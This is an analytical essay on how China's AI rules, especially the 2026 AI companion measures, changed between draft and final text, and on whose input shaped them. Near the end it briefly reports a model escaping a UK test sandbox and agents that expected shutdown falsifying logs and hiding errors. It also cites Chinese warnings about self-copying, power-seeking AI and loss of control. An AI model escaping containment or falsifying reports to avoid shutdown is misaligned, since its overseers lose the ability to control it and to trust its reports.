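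The final text dropped the human takeover requirement, the templates, and the explicit duty to assess every user's emotions and dependence. Providers must now generate comforting replies, encourage the user to seek help, and intervene with "necessary measures" if the user is clearly in danger. They must still contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, and must also do so when a user faces a serious financial loss.

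The draft required providers to collect contacts only from minors and elderly users, but the final text requires them to collect contacts from all users, along with their ages. If an adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, the company may therefore tell a relative. Daum's worry about privacy applies here too, although a call to a relative could save the user's life.

### Children

The final text bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and other "virtual intimate relationship" services for everyone under 18. The draft would have allowed companion services for minors if a guardian agreed. The final text also bans content that might lead minors to imitate unsafe behaviour, develop extreme emotions or pick up bad habits. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China, concluded that the CAC had "notably strengthened"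 child protection while making the rest of the rule easier for industry.

That is right about the ban, but the final text gives parents less control over other companion services than the draft did. The draft required a guardian's consent for anyone under 18 to use them, while the final text requires it only for children under 14. The final text also drops a provision that let guardians have a minor's chat history deleted, and a special requirement for guardians' consent before companies share data collected in minor mode, a restricted version of the service.

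Geopolitechs had criticised the consent requirement because a company would have needed consent from both a 16-year-old and the teenager's guardian to handle the same data. It had also criticised the deletion right because a parent could have erased years of conversations with a virtual companion that was the teenager's only outlet for stress. The changes fit these objections closely, but the Personal Information Protection Law also sets its age threshold at 14, so a government lawyer could have proposed the new age limit without reading any comments.

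The ban's scope is also unclear. A virtual girlfriend clearly counts as an intimate relationship, but a virtual best friend may not. If it doesn't, a 15-year-old can now use one without a parent's consent, which the draft would not have allowed.

### Elderly users

The draft banned services from imitating an elderly user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. Under the final text, which dropped this ban, providers should guide elderly users, warn them of risks and answer their requests for help. The general ban on manipulating users into harmful decisions still applies, so a service that poses as a user's grandson to talk them out of their savings would remain illegal.

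One possible reason for the deletion is that the draft encouraged companionship for the elderly but banned what may be its most appealing form, since some Chinese users have recreated dead relatives with customised voices and personalities. The CAC may also have wanted to deal with imitation in a separate rule for digital humans, on which it was consulting in the same months. Han Kun Law Offices describes that rule as filling a gap in the regulation of virtual figures. Neither reason would explain why the CAC kept virtual relatives away from children, who might miss a dead grandparent just as much. However, the CAC had a much longer record of putting protection first for children.

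### Addiction, assessments and fines

The two-hour reminder remained, with a small change. Users now see a message about the time they have spent instead of advice to pause, and the message must reappear every two hours. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) and Sixth Tone describe the reminder as meant for users who seem dependent, but the translated text applies it to anyone who uses the service continuously.

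The user thresholds for a security assessment also stayed the same, at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. They matter less than they may appear to, because a provider must complete an assessment when it launches a human-like service or adds a related function, however few users it has. Reaching a threshold only triggers another assessment.

The final text expands some of companies' duties. It bans "excessively catering" to users in a way that makes them dependent and damages their real relationships. It also extends the right to leave a conversation easily from companion services to all services under the rule, and forbids providers from delaying users by continuing to talk. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, said studies abroad had found chatbots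 making users feel guilty for leaving. The new wording directly addresses this problem, though Xin did not link the research to it.

The most surprising addition to the final text is fines, which the draft did not contain. After consultation on the deep synthesis provisions and the generative AI measures, the CAC had removed its own fines. Under the 2026 measures, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can lose the right to offer the service and be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If a violation harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan, or about $15,000 to $30,000. These amounts are too small to deter a company the size of ByteDance, but it is hard to imagine any company asking for them.

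### What users of companion apps wanted

Lawyers, scholars and industry commentators published objections to the draft, but the clearest evidence of what users thought comes from July, too late to influence the text. After Doubao and Qwen announced that they would close their personas, some people on the social platform Rednote mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners. Others were angry about losing a companion they had come to see as a lover over two years of daily conversation. Some parents of young children were relieved.

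Some of these users may have written to the CAC in January, but they might have had little reason to. The draft regulated companions without banning them for adults, and few users could have guessed that the largest platforms would remove their personas altogether.

### Scoring the forecasts

Singer and Sheehan published their analysis of the draft on 26 February 2026, 43 days before the final text came out, which gives a rare chance to check written forecasts against a final Chinese rule. The table also includes Daum's objection, although Daum was not predicting what the CAC would do.

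| View published before the final text | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for training is a "prime candidate" for softening or removal (Singer and Sheehan) | Consent needed only for sensitive information | Right |
| The CAC is unlikely to burden all chatbots so heavily (Singer and Sheehan) | Only continuous emotional interaction counts | Right |
| The rule might target a type of behaviour, not a type of product (Singer and Sheehan) | Behaviour decides, with a list of product types as a guide | Mostly right |
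| Human takeover could make a crisis worse (Daum) | Takeover removed | Objection met, but not a forecast |

Singer and Sheehan did much better than the specialists in the 2023 DigiChina forum, but they could learn from how the generative AI measures had been rewritten. They reasoned that the CAC had been simplifying compliance for three years to protect China's competitiveness, and that losing conversation data would seriously harm it.

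Their success is still limited evidence. Someone who simply assumed that the CAC softens whatever is expensive for the whole AI industry would have got the first two forecasts right, and would also have predicted that the human takeover requirement would be dropped. They would have missed the ban on virtual partners for minors and the new fines, as Singer and Sheehan did. Singer and Sheehan may also have known more than an ordinary reader of the draft, since Singer organises Track 2 dialogues, which are unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts.

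After the final text appeared, the newsletter AI Safety China wrote that the CAC had removed requirements that were difficult to implement at scale, "as we anticipated". Its claim to have predicted this deserves less weight than Singer and Sheehan's forecasts because it doesn't restate the prediction or give its date.

The forecasts show that an outsider could predict the main concessions from officials' known priorities, without seeing any comments. But the comments may still have mattered. Singer and Sheehan expected the CAC to soften the consent clause as it gathered feedback, so it may have learned from companies' complaints how burdensome the clause would be.

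### Why the CAC loosened some duties and tightened others

Official explanations of the final text are too general to show whether public consultation changed the measures. A CAC official gave their aims as sound development, national security and the protection of lawful rights. These closely repeat Article 1, which already listed the same aims in the draft. The official account in China Daily's *New rules on AI set to protect minors* (2026) presents the measures as balancing innovation with safety and the public interest.

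Cost explains a good part of the pattern. The consent clause and the human takeover requirement would have cost companies more with every additional user, and the draft's broad scope might have extended them to most chatbots in China. The ban on virtual partners for minors affects one product and one group of users. A forecast cited by Just Security expects users aged 18 to 24 to account for about 65% of the companion market in 2027, which would leave minors with at most about a third. Once the CAC had excluded ordinary assistants, it could be stricter with companion apps without slowing the rest of the industry.

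Companies would also have struggled to defend selling virtual partners to children. A *People's Daily* commentary on the ban accused them of profiting from minors' wish to be cared for. It argued that virtual partners waste study time, weaken social skills and sometimes hide pornographic or violent content, and that many apps' minor modes were a formality teenagers could easily get around. The Party had decided long before this consultation that protecting minors could justify strict limits on technology, such as those on video games. Separate measures on classifying online information that may harm minors took effect on 1 March 2026, while officials were revising the draft.

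A ban may even be easier for companies than the draft's consent requirement, under which a provider of virtual partners would have had to obtain and verify a guardian's consent for each minor. The provider now has to keep minors from using virtual partners, which an inspector can check by registering as a 15-year-old and looking for a virtual partner.

But the ban works only if the provider knows which users are minors. The draft required providers to switch anyone suspected of being a minor to minor mode. The final text requires "effective measures" to identify minors, and the switch is required only once the provider has identified the user as one. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, said only that the app "may" verify ages. Users could enter minor mode by declaring that they were under age, and children could avoid it by registering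 with an adult's phone number or identity number. A *Beijing Daily* investigation found that only four characters remained in minor mode: a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese.

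## Whose input shows in the final texts

The table compares the five cases. The second column shows the number of days from the draft to the final text, with the number of days after the comment deadline in brackets.

| Rules | Days from draft to final | Signing bodies, draft and final | Main loosening | Main tightening | What never moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep synthesis, 2022 | 317 (286) | 1, then 3 | Suppliers lose most of a provider's duties | Regulators can order suspensions | Identity checks on users |
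| Generative AI, 2023 | 93 (64) | 1, then 7 | Research and internal use exempt; accuracy becomes a matter of effort | CAC can have foreign services blocked | Core Socialist Values |
| Labelling, 2025 | 181 (151) | 1, then 4 | App stores check documents, not functions | More agencies enforce the rules | Platforms' three-step check |
| Ethics review, 2026 | 210 or 225 (179) | 11, then 10 | Developers need not assess misuse | Service centres cannot review a project twice | List of activities that need outside experts |
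| AI companions, 2026 | 104 (75) | 1, then 5 | Only continuous emotional interaction counts; narrower consent rule | Virtual partners banned for minors; new fines | User numbers that trigger an assessment |

The ethics figures cover the period up to the date on the final text, which the industry ministry announced two weeks after that date. There are two totals because some sources date the draft to 22 August 2025 and others to 7 August.

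Officials finished the rules on generative AI and AI companions fastest and also rewrote them most. If the changes had come mainly from slow negotiation, the rules that took longer should have changed more. Both drafts threatened products that companies were selling or about to launch, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. But the deep synthesis provisions took longest and still changed a good deal, so speed is not a reliable sign of how much a draft changed.

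None of the final texts gives companies more room on political content. In ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, predicted that the CAC would water down the requirement for companions' training data to reflect Core Socialist Values, because officials would struggle to enforce it. The CAC kept that requirement, though it dropped a related one about traditional culture. A requirement that protects the Party's ideology can evidently survive even if it is hard to enforce.

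### Where comments enter the process

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rule-making as a funnel with four layers. The first is a real-world development, such as a new product or a scandal. In the second, Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities shape how officials understand the problem and which answers they rule out. In the third, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and company lobbyists propose solutions and attack each other's. In the fourth, Party and state agencies write the text. Ideas can also travel back up the funnel.

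Sheehan found no sign that Xi had personally managed the early AI rules, as he did the "zero Covid" policy. State media did not credit him with directing them, and the rules lacked the uncompromising style of the policies he has taken over. That left room for debate at lower levels. Sheehan thinks the debate was unusually open because the questions were technical and new, and ministries and state-owned companies had not spent decades defending positions on them.

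The CAC also needs outside help because, despite its long experience of controlling online content, it has limited expertise in the law and technology of AI. According to Sheehan, more than 100 experts may advise on a single rule. Some offer general ideas, others draft passages, and the CAC sometimes sets up a formal drafting group. The choice of experts depends partly on which CAC bureau is in charge. The bureau for cyber rule of law appears to have drafted the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, while the cybersecurity coordination bureau appears to have drafted the rules on generative AI. Outsiders can sometimes tell which bureau is in charge from the address given for public comments.

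For the first two AI rules, the text went to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public, and finally back to the ministries. For a public suggestion to reach the final text, the CAC had to accept it, and it then had to remain through a last round in which only agencies took part. Sheehan adds that the order is not the same for every rule.

The rest of this section grades the evidence of each group's influence. Influence is documented if a public record or an insider links the group to a change, and plausible if the group wanted the change and had a way to ask for it but other explanations also fit.

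### Other agencies

Other agencies gained powers in the final texts, which name new supervisors and assign them work. Nobody else had much reason to ask for that. It is plausible, but not documented, that the agencies also obtained lighter duties for companies.

The best candidate for that second role is the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. It was the second of seven agencies to sign the generative AI measures. Singer and Sheehan (2025) explain in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that the order of signatures partly reflects an agency's influence, which affects its budget and its officials' careers. In the same period, the planning agency was pushing for checks on how new rules would affect the economy and business confidence.

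Of the four rules that the CAC led, the planning agency signed only the two on generative AI and AI companions. The CAC also made its most valuable concessions to industry on those two. If the agency had signed two of the four at random, it would have picked that pair one time in six. The match may reflect the agency's influence, but the agency may instead join when a rule matters to the economy, which is also when companies lobby hardest.

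### Large companies

Sun and Zeng could only infer lobbying on the generative AI draft from the match between companies' requests and the final text, but Singer and Sheehan report it directly. They write that large technology companies "quietly lobbied" for changes similar to those that scholars wanted, and that Baidu was the most prominent. Baidu had a product at stake, since it had released its chatbot Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft appeared. Singer and Sheehan do not name the officials Baidu approached or the clauses it discussed, so the lobbying's effect on any one clause is plausible but not documented.

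Companies also regularly talk to the CAC outside public consultations. Sheehan (2026) writes in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that the first meetings about algorithms took place in 2022, when officials still knew little about how algorithms worked. Since then, the two sides have met frequently to design tests and review the results. Sheehan thinks officials now understand AI much better and enforce the rules more reasonably. Companies with this access have little need to email public comments. Smaller firms may have had less say. Sheehan reports that some companies looked at the requirements for generative AI and moved into industrial uses instead.

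Chinese company staff also criticise drafts in public. Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, wrote on WeChat that the companion draft imposed very heavy obligations and that AI companies would probably object together. Chen's main example was the consent clause. Under the existing standard, companies may train on conversations by default if users can reach the off switch within four clicks. Chen asked whether readers would agree to such training if asked as soon as they opened the app. Chen correctly expected the final text to differ significantly from the draft.

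In the companion case, the Geopolitechs blog's objections about teenagers' consent and deleted chat records closely match the final text. According to ChinAI, an analyst at a large Chinese technology company writes the blog, so the match is at least as good a sign of company influence as of public influence.

### Scholars and standards experts

Evidence of legal scholars' influence comes from one case, the generative AI consultation. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific amendments, and Singer and Sheehan conclude that the final text reflected many of these amendments. The articles are dated, so outsiders can compare them with the final text.

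Many of these scholars are also insiders, though. Zhang Linghan, the Beijing law professor, wrote an officially approved commentary on the labelling measures. The title of Zhang's analysis of the looser approach to generative AI is based on a phrase common in Party circles, which Singer and Sheehan translate as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Such a phrase lets a scholar defend lighter rules without appearing to put security second. Brussee supposed that companies could have argued this way, and Zhang's title shows that the argument was acceptable in print.

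The scholar Hong Yanqing offered the CAC a detailed test for "emotional interaction" in the companion rules, but the final text does not use it.

Standards experts' input is documented in the standards themselves, but there is little evidence of it in the rules. According to the newsletter AI Safety China, two research institutes linked to the industry ministry plan to write standards for the 2026 ethics measures, on topics such as risk assessment and reviewers' skills. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is also considering setting up a review centre, so it could end up writing the standards for a service it sells. Concordia AI, which publishes the newsletter, reports that it has joined TC260's new working group on AI safety, so membership is not limited to companies and state institutes.

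### Ordinary users and parents

Users have influenced one Chinese AI rule in a documented way, through public outcry rather than by commenting on it. Anger over delivery workers' conditions led to protections in the recommendation-algorithm rule. Sheehan thinks the CAC responds to public anger more than most agencies do because it monitors online discussion. That helps people whose complaints spread widely, as the couriers' did, more than it helps a user with a detailed objection to one clause.

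Parents may have influenced the ban on virtual partners for minors. State media reported on children harmed by companion apps, and the Party already favoured strict protection of minors. But no published comment from a parent matches the wording of the ban.

There is no evidence that comments ordinary users sent to the CAC influenced any of the four rules it led, partly because the CAC keeps them secret.

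### Foreign companies

Foreign business groups often publish what they send to Chinese officials, so outsiders can see what they asked for. In one well-documented case outside AI, the US-China Business Council and other American groups commented extensively on the draft Foreign Investment Law, which the legislature passed in 2019. They objected in particular to officials forcing companies to hand over technology.

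According to Barry, who works for the council, the drafters changed provisions to include "the spirit of what was proposed" without copying foreign groups' wording. They also added a ban on regulators disclosing companies' trade secrets, which Barry attributes to external pressure. The US government was pressing China on technology transfer in trade talks at the time, so US pressure may have influenced the change more than the council's letter did. Only 391 people and organisations commented on the law, making 1,399 submissions, so each foreign group made up a larger share of the input than it would have in a consultation with more participants.

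The council wrote again in November 2019 about the regulations that would implement the law. US-China Business Council's *Comments on the People’s Republic of China’s Foreign Investment Law Implementing Regulations* (2019) goes through the draft article by article and includes several requests about consultation itself:

- a comment period of at least 30 days, and ideally at least 60;
- one public channel for drafts and comments, open to foreign companies;
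- written reasons whenever officials reject a suggestion, after they have reported the matter to the next level of government;
- at least 60 days for comments on every draft standard.

The council noted that the draft had ignored its earlier request for a single channel with 60 days for comments.

The CAC's later AI consultations did little of what the council asked. Its four drafts were open for comment for 30 to 32 days, which meets the council's minimum but is only about half its ideal. The mandatory labelling standard was open for 60 days. The consultation on AI companions ran over New Year. The CAC still gives no reasons for rejecting a comment.

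Foreign complaints were worse before 2018. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley told Barry that many central departments used to allow only 10 to 15 days for comments on major regulations. Some departments posted the notice several days into the comment period or in an obscure place, and some online forms had too little space.

There is no evidence that foreign companies obtained a change to the AI rules themselves. European companies' questions about labelling had little visible effect. The only new clause on foreign services in the generative AI measures made those services easier to block. Foreign developers had less to lose than Chinese ones, since services such as ChatGPT were not officially available in mainland China.

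Foreign ideas seem to influence Chinese rules more than foreign comments do. While the CAC was consulting experts on recommendation algorithms, one pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms its agencies use. China later set up its own registry, though for companies' algorithms rather than the government's. Sheehan cannot say whether New York's example influenced it, because a Chinese scholar had proposed a registry in 2016. The rules on companion chatbots may be another case. In October 2025, California passed a law requiring these chatbots to remind users to take a break after three hours, and China's draft that December set the reminder at two. Singer and Sheehan suspect that such similarities are no coincidence, because Chinese AI policy experts follow American regulation closely and often adapt it.

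### The data-export rules as a test

Foreign companies had much more at stake in the rules on sending data abroad. The 2022 measures required companies to pass a CAC security assessment before exporting certain data. A company needed one if, for example, it had sent the personal data of 100,000 people abroad since the start of the previous year. A retailer that kept the records of 300,000 Chinese customers at a foreign head office could easily reach that number.

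Brussee describes the result as "mass paralysis" in the local CAC offices that had to process the applications. The looser 2024 provisions raised the threshold for non-sensitive personal data to one million people, counted from the start of the current year, so the retailer no longer needed an assessment.

Businesses raised concerns, but the CAC did not act on them in 2022. It made the change two years later, after its own offices had failed to cope.

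The offices' complaints may have been more persuasive because their backlog was visible inside the agency and officials could not dismiss it as self-serving. But the leadership also had a strong reason to make life easier for multinational companies, because foreign investment in China turned negative in 2023, as Singer and Sheehan note. Brussee does not attribute the reversal directly to public consultation.

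Foreign companies therefore plausibly had influence in this case, though not mainly as commenters. Their applications overwhelmed the system, and China wanted their investment back. After ignoring a good comment, the CAC also spent about two years running a procedure that it then largely dismantled.

### Do the comments matter?

Suppose that the CAC had deleted every emailed comment unread. A sceptic would expect the final texts to look much the same.

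Without public comments, the ministries would still have reviewed the drafts before and after publication, companies would still have made their case in meetings, and the leadership would have had the same priorities. Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders loosen control of technology when they think the country is behind and the economy is weak, and tighten it when they think the country is strong. ChatGPT had surprised them, growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. On this view, the generative AI draft was bound to be softened. The CAC also adopted its revised text only 13 days after comments closed, which fits this view. For the companion rules, Singer and Sheehan predicted the main concessions without seeing any comments.

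The sceptic can also point to the data-export rules, where written warnings achieved little until the system broke down.

The opposite case is that a weak economy can explain why officials wanted a lighter rule, but not how they knew which clauses to lighten. The CAC had limited expertise in AI, and it learned from published criticism which duties companies could not meet. Several specific requests then appeared in the final texts. Seven scholars asked the CAC to require security assessments only for services that could influence public opinion, and it agreed. After critics of the companion draft attacked the consent clause, the CAC narrowed it to sensitive information. Nobody has shown that the CAC would have found the same solutions on its own.

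Each solution also had another source, which weakens this argument. Earlier rules already contained the threshold for assessments, and the narrower consent clause follows the Personal Information Protection Law. None of the five cases contains an unusual solution proposed only by a single outsider with no other access to officials.

Sceptics have a stronger case against the emailed comments than against publishing the draft. Once a draft is public, scholars can hold a roundtable on it, a company's lawyers can list the clauses that are impossible to meet, and a ministry that lost an earlier argument can use their objections to reopen it. Most of the visible pressure in 2023 came through articles and meetings about the public draft. If the CAC had circulated it only among agencies and invited companies, it might have softened the accuracy clause anyway, but fewer people could have told it how.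 The emails may also have had some effect, but the public record offers no way to measure it.

### The drafts that will test this

Two CAC drafts from 2026 provide new evidence. One covers digital virtual humans, which are computer-generated figures that look like people and may talk, interact and have a personality. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* reports that the consultation opened in April and closed on 6 May. The draft requires algorithm filing and security assessments for services that can sway public opinion, and sets rules on labels, personality rights and minors. It also requires providers and users to set up risk monitoring, emergency response and measures against addiction.

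That last duty looks impractical if "users" includes a shopkeeper who sells through an avatar. Companies, ministries and ordinary commenters all have reasons to oppose it, so its removal would reveal little about whose comments had an effect. A change that only one group wants would be more informative. For example, some families want to keep a digital version of a dead relative. If the final text protected them in terms they had published and no company had asked for, that would be the first good evidence that ordinary commenters had influenced a clause in an AI rule.

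No final text seems to have appeared by early December 2026, about seven months after the deadline. Among the CAC's AI rules compared here, only the deep synthesis provisions took longer.

The CAC published the other draft, a law against cyberbullying, on 29 July. It covers abuse carried out with AI, according to AsiaOne's *China releases draft cyberbullying law covering AI-enabled abuse* (2026). Comments closed on 28 August, as Milwaukee Sun's *China drafts new law to curb cyberbullying* reports.

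Under the 60-article draft, platforms could be fined 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $300,000 to $1.5 million) for violations with particularly serious consequences (Du 2026, *Internet platforms violating rules may face fines up to 10 million yuan*). The top fine is 50 times the highest in the companion measures, so platforms have a strong reason to lobby. They would also have to detect abuse automatically, let users block incoming messages with one click and keep blacklists of repeat offenders (Stan 2026, *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse*). The question-and-answer site Zhihu has already begun to limit anonymity in anticipation. A platform has less reason to fight a clause it has already paid to comply with, and may even want its competitors to bear the same cost.

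Brussee found that the CAC's rules on online content usually change little, while its rules on disputes between users and companies change more. Cyberbullying involves both, so the findings don't clearly predict how much this draft will change. The outcome should be easier to study than that of an AI rule, because a law has to go through the legislature, which publishes its drafts and counts the comments. The last reported step was the CAC's own consultation, and the State Council would normally have to approve the bill before lawmakers see it.

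The standard TC260 is preparing to accompany the companion measures will offer smaller-scale evidence of whose input is adopted. Singer and Sheehan expected it to define when a chatbot is having an "emotional interaction", a term the final measures leave undefined. Hong's test could return in this standard, and Hong is a member of the committee.

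## What this means for international dialogue on AI safety

Foreign researchers and governments who worry about advanced AI mostly want China to guard against misuse, where people use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. Chinese companies build some of the world's strongest models, and foreigners cannot regulate them, so anyone abroad who wants Chinese rules on these dangers has to persuade Chinese officials.

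### How foreign concerns can reach Chinese drafters

Written comments are the simplest channel, but there is no documented case of foreign companies or safety organisations using them to change China's AI rules.

Track 2 dialogue has lasted longer. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security since October 2019, according to CISS (2026). In Brookings' *From Geneva*, a mid-2026 interview, the American participant R. David Edelman discusses AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks as concerns the two sides share. The talks could influence Chinese rules if Chinese participants also advise drafters. But the meetings are private, so outsiders cannot connect any round with a clause in a Chinese rule.

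Joint papers are easier to trace. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, May 2024) warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Three of the co-authors, Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Xue Lan, work at Tsinghua University, whose public policy school published a full Chinese translation. Officials could therefore read the warning in Chinese and see that prominent Chinese scholars had co-written it.

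Test results from Britain and China offer another way to raise AI safety with Chinese regulators, who can't easily dismiss them as an American worry. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the closed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. AI Safety China describes a study by a Beijing university and the telecoms company China Mobile that put ten leading models in situations where they could finish a task only by doing something malicious. Eight of them misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and agents that expected to be shut down falsified logs and hid errors.

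Experts also exchange ideas in standards bodies. China has led work on 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). It has also worked with several countries on a guideline about generative AI risks, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data. On 3 November 2026, the planning agency called for countries to develop safety standards together, according to a report on the news site Sina.

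#### Talks between the governments

Official AI talks between the United States and China restarted in 2026 but had produced little detail by early December. President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed to launch a new round of safety talks, while *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that nobody formalised the idea at the time.

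On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and announced that the dialogue had been established. Washington had wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Bessent also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how this would work. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that such a system does not require strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. It would also need named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures.

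Earlier direct lines between the US and Chinese governments have not always worked. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also pointed out that the plan leaves out the private sector, although companies are likely to notice an AI incident first.

Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Thibodeau (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.

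These talks are also not closely connected to the people who write Chinese AI rules. He Lifeng oversees economic policy, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) presents the September exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. Unless the CAC takes part, another part of the Chinese government must relay any concern raised there before it can affect a draft.

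### From a lawsuit in Florida to a Chinese rule

The best-documented foreign influence on a recent Chinese AI rule came through none of these channels. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son's suicide, alleging that an AI character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Singer and Sheehan report that people in Chinese policy circles frequently cited the case, and that this attention led TC260 to include the risk of addiction to human-like AI products in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. The Framework is an influential but non-binding catalogue of AI risks and responses. The CAC published its draft measures on human-like interactive AI about three months later.

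The American case was probably not the only cause, because China had its own reports of a child harmed by companion apps and a long record of limiting minors' use of video games. The lawsuit gave officials a vivid example of a danger they were already inclined to regulate, and they already had tools such as minor mode.

Chinese experts followed American news and picked out what they found useful. Nobody seems to have drawn China's attention to the lawsuit in order to change Chinese policy. A foreign government or court may therefore influence Chinese rules more by dealing publicly with a harm at home than by writing to Beijing about it.

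### Loss of control and misuse have moved more slowly

Chinese officials wrote about loss of control and misuse before they put addiction to AI companions into the Framework, but they have not yet issued a binding rule devoted to loss of control or to misuse.

| | Addiction to AI companions | Loss of control | Misuse for attacks or weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards and frameworks | Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260's chatbot requirements, February 2024; Framework, September 2024 | TC260's chatbot requirements, February 2024 |
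| Top-level statements | None needed | Xi's speech, July 2026 | Xi's general call to manage AI risks, July 2026 |
| Draft of a dedicated binding rule | December 2025 | None by early December 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

#### What the Framework added

The first edition of the Framework, published in September 2024, said that a future AI that acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power could not be ruled out. Such an AI might then compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and it introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website later said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

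These passages resemble the warnings of foreign scientists, and the first edition appeared four months after the joint paper in *Science*. But the paper cannot have introduced the idea, because TC260 had warned in February 2024 about AI that copies or modifies itself. Chinese readers had seen the argument even earlier, in 2023, when the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, published a roundtable with Zeng Yi, Chen Jie and Li Zheng on an international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had signed the statement and defended it in the roundtable. According to China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng told a *People's Daily* commentator in February 2026 that superintelligence, AI that surpasses humans in every respect, might turn out malevolent and that safety should come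 first.

The idea has reached China through several routes at once and has had Chinese advocates for years. Outsiders cannot tell which route mattered most.

The translator David Cowhig (2026) published a ChatGPT answer that mentions a Framework 3.0 dated 14 September 2026, but his post is too weak a source to establish that the document exists.

#### From principles to guidelines for agents

The most concrete step so far concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines asking developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The listed risks include "operational loss of control", a term that could cover anything from a malfunction to a system that resists its owner.

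TC260 also published a 90-page report on agents, which AI Safety China summarises. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one or two years. Most of the threats are immediate, such as leaked data and tools used without permission, but the proposed remedies include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene. These would also help against a more dangerous loss of control.

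#### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that the most capable AI models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to Thibodeau, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November in an extract from the essay, so its editors were evidently comfortable with it.

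Thibodeau adds some reasons for caution. The Chinese term can also refer more loosely to a "burst" of intelligence, some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and the essay does not call for slower development.

The essay's proposals are also much milder than its warning. It recommends starting international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health, disaster relief and services for ordinary people, and building trust from there. It says distrust between the great powers makes progress difficult on joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. The essay recommends leaving these hardest subjects until later, whereas a foreign official who read only its sentence about human survival would expect China to put loss of control at the top of the agenda.

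The essay treats misuse as a present danger, reporting that criminals used AI in 2026 to automate attacks on water and power systems in several cities around the world. This is close to what Washington wanted to discuss in September, which makes cyberattacks the most promising shared subject. But each government fears the other's models as well as criminals. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote, also in September, that American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure.

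Officials have been more cautious about turning concern over misuse into duties for companies. The 2026 ethics review measures even dropped a requirement that developers assess misuse of their technology.

Addiction probably became a rule faster than loss of control because it had identifiable victims, a specific product to restrict and existing tools. Loss of control has no widely known Chinese victim, and there is not yet an agreed test for it that inspectors could apply.

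### Is influence greatest before a draft appears?

The clearest traces of outside ideas in these rules come from before the drafts were published. Tencent's report had popularised the term "deep synthesis" before the CAC drafted its rule, anger over the treatment of couriers preceded the draft on recommendation algorithms, and Character.AI was a familiar case before the draft on AI companions. By the time a draft is public, the agency has usually settled which dangers the rule will address.

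However, the public record contains only the early ideas that succeeded, because those that officials rejected before publication leave no trace. Domestic critics also won large changes to the generative AI measures after the draft came out. The period before a draft is published seems to matter most for getting a danger onto the agenda, but the comment period can still change how much companies must do about it.

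Foreigners have a stronger reason to act early, because there is no documented case of them influencing AI rules after publication. The closest case is the Foreign Investment Law, where American trade pressure supported the business groups' comments.

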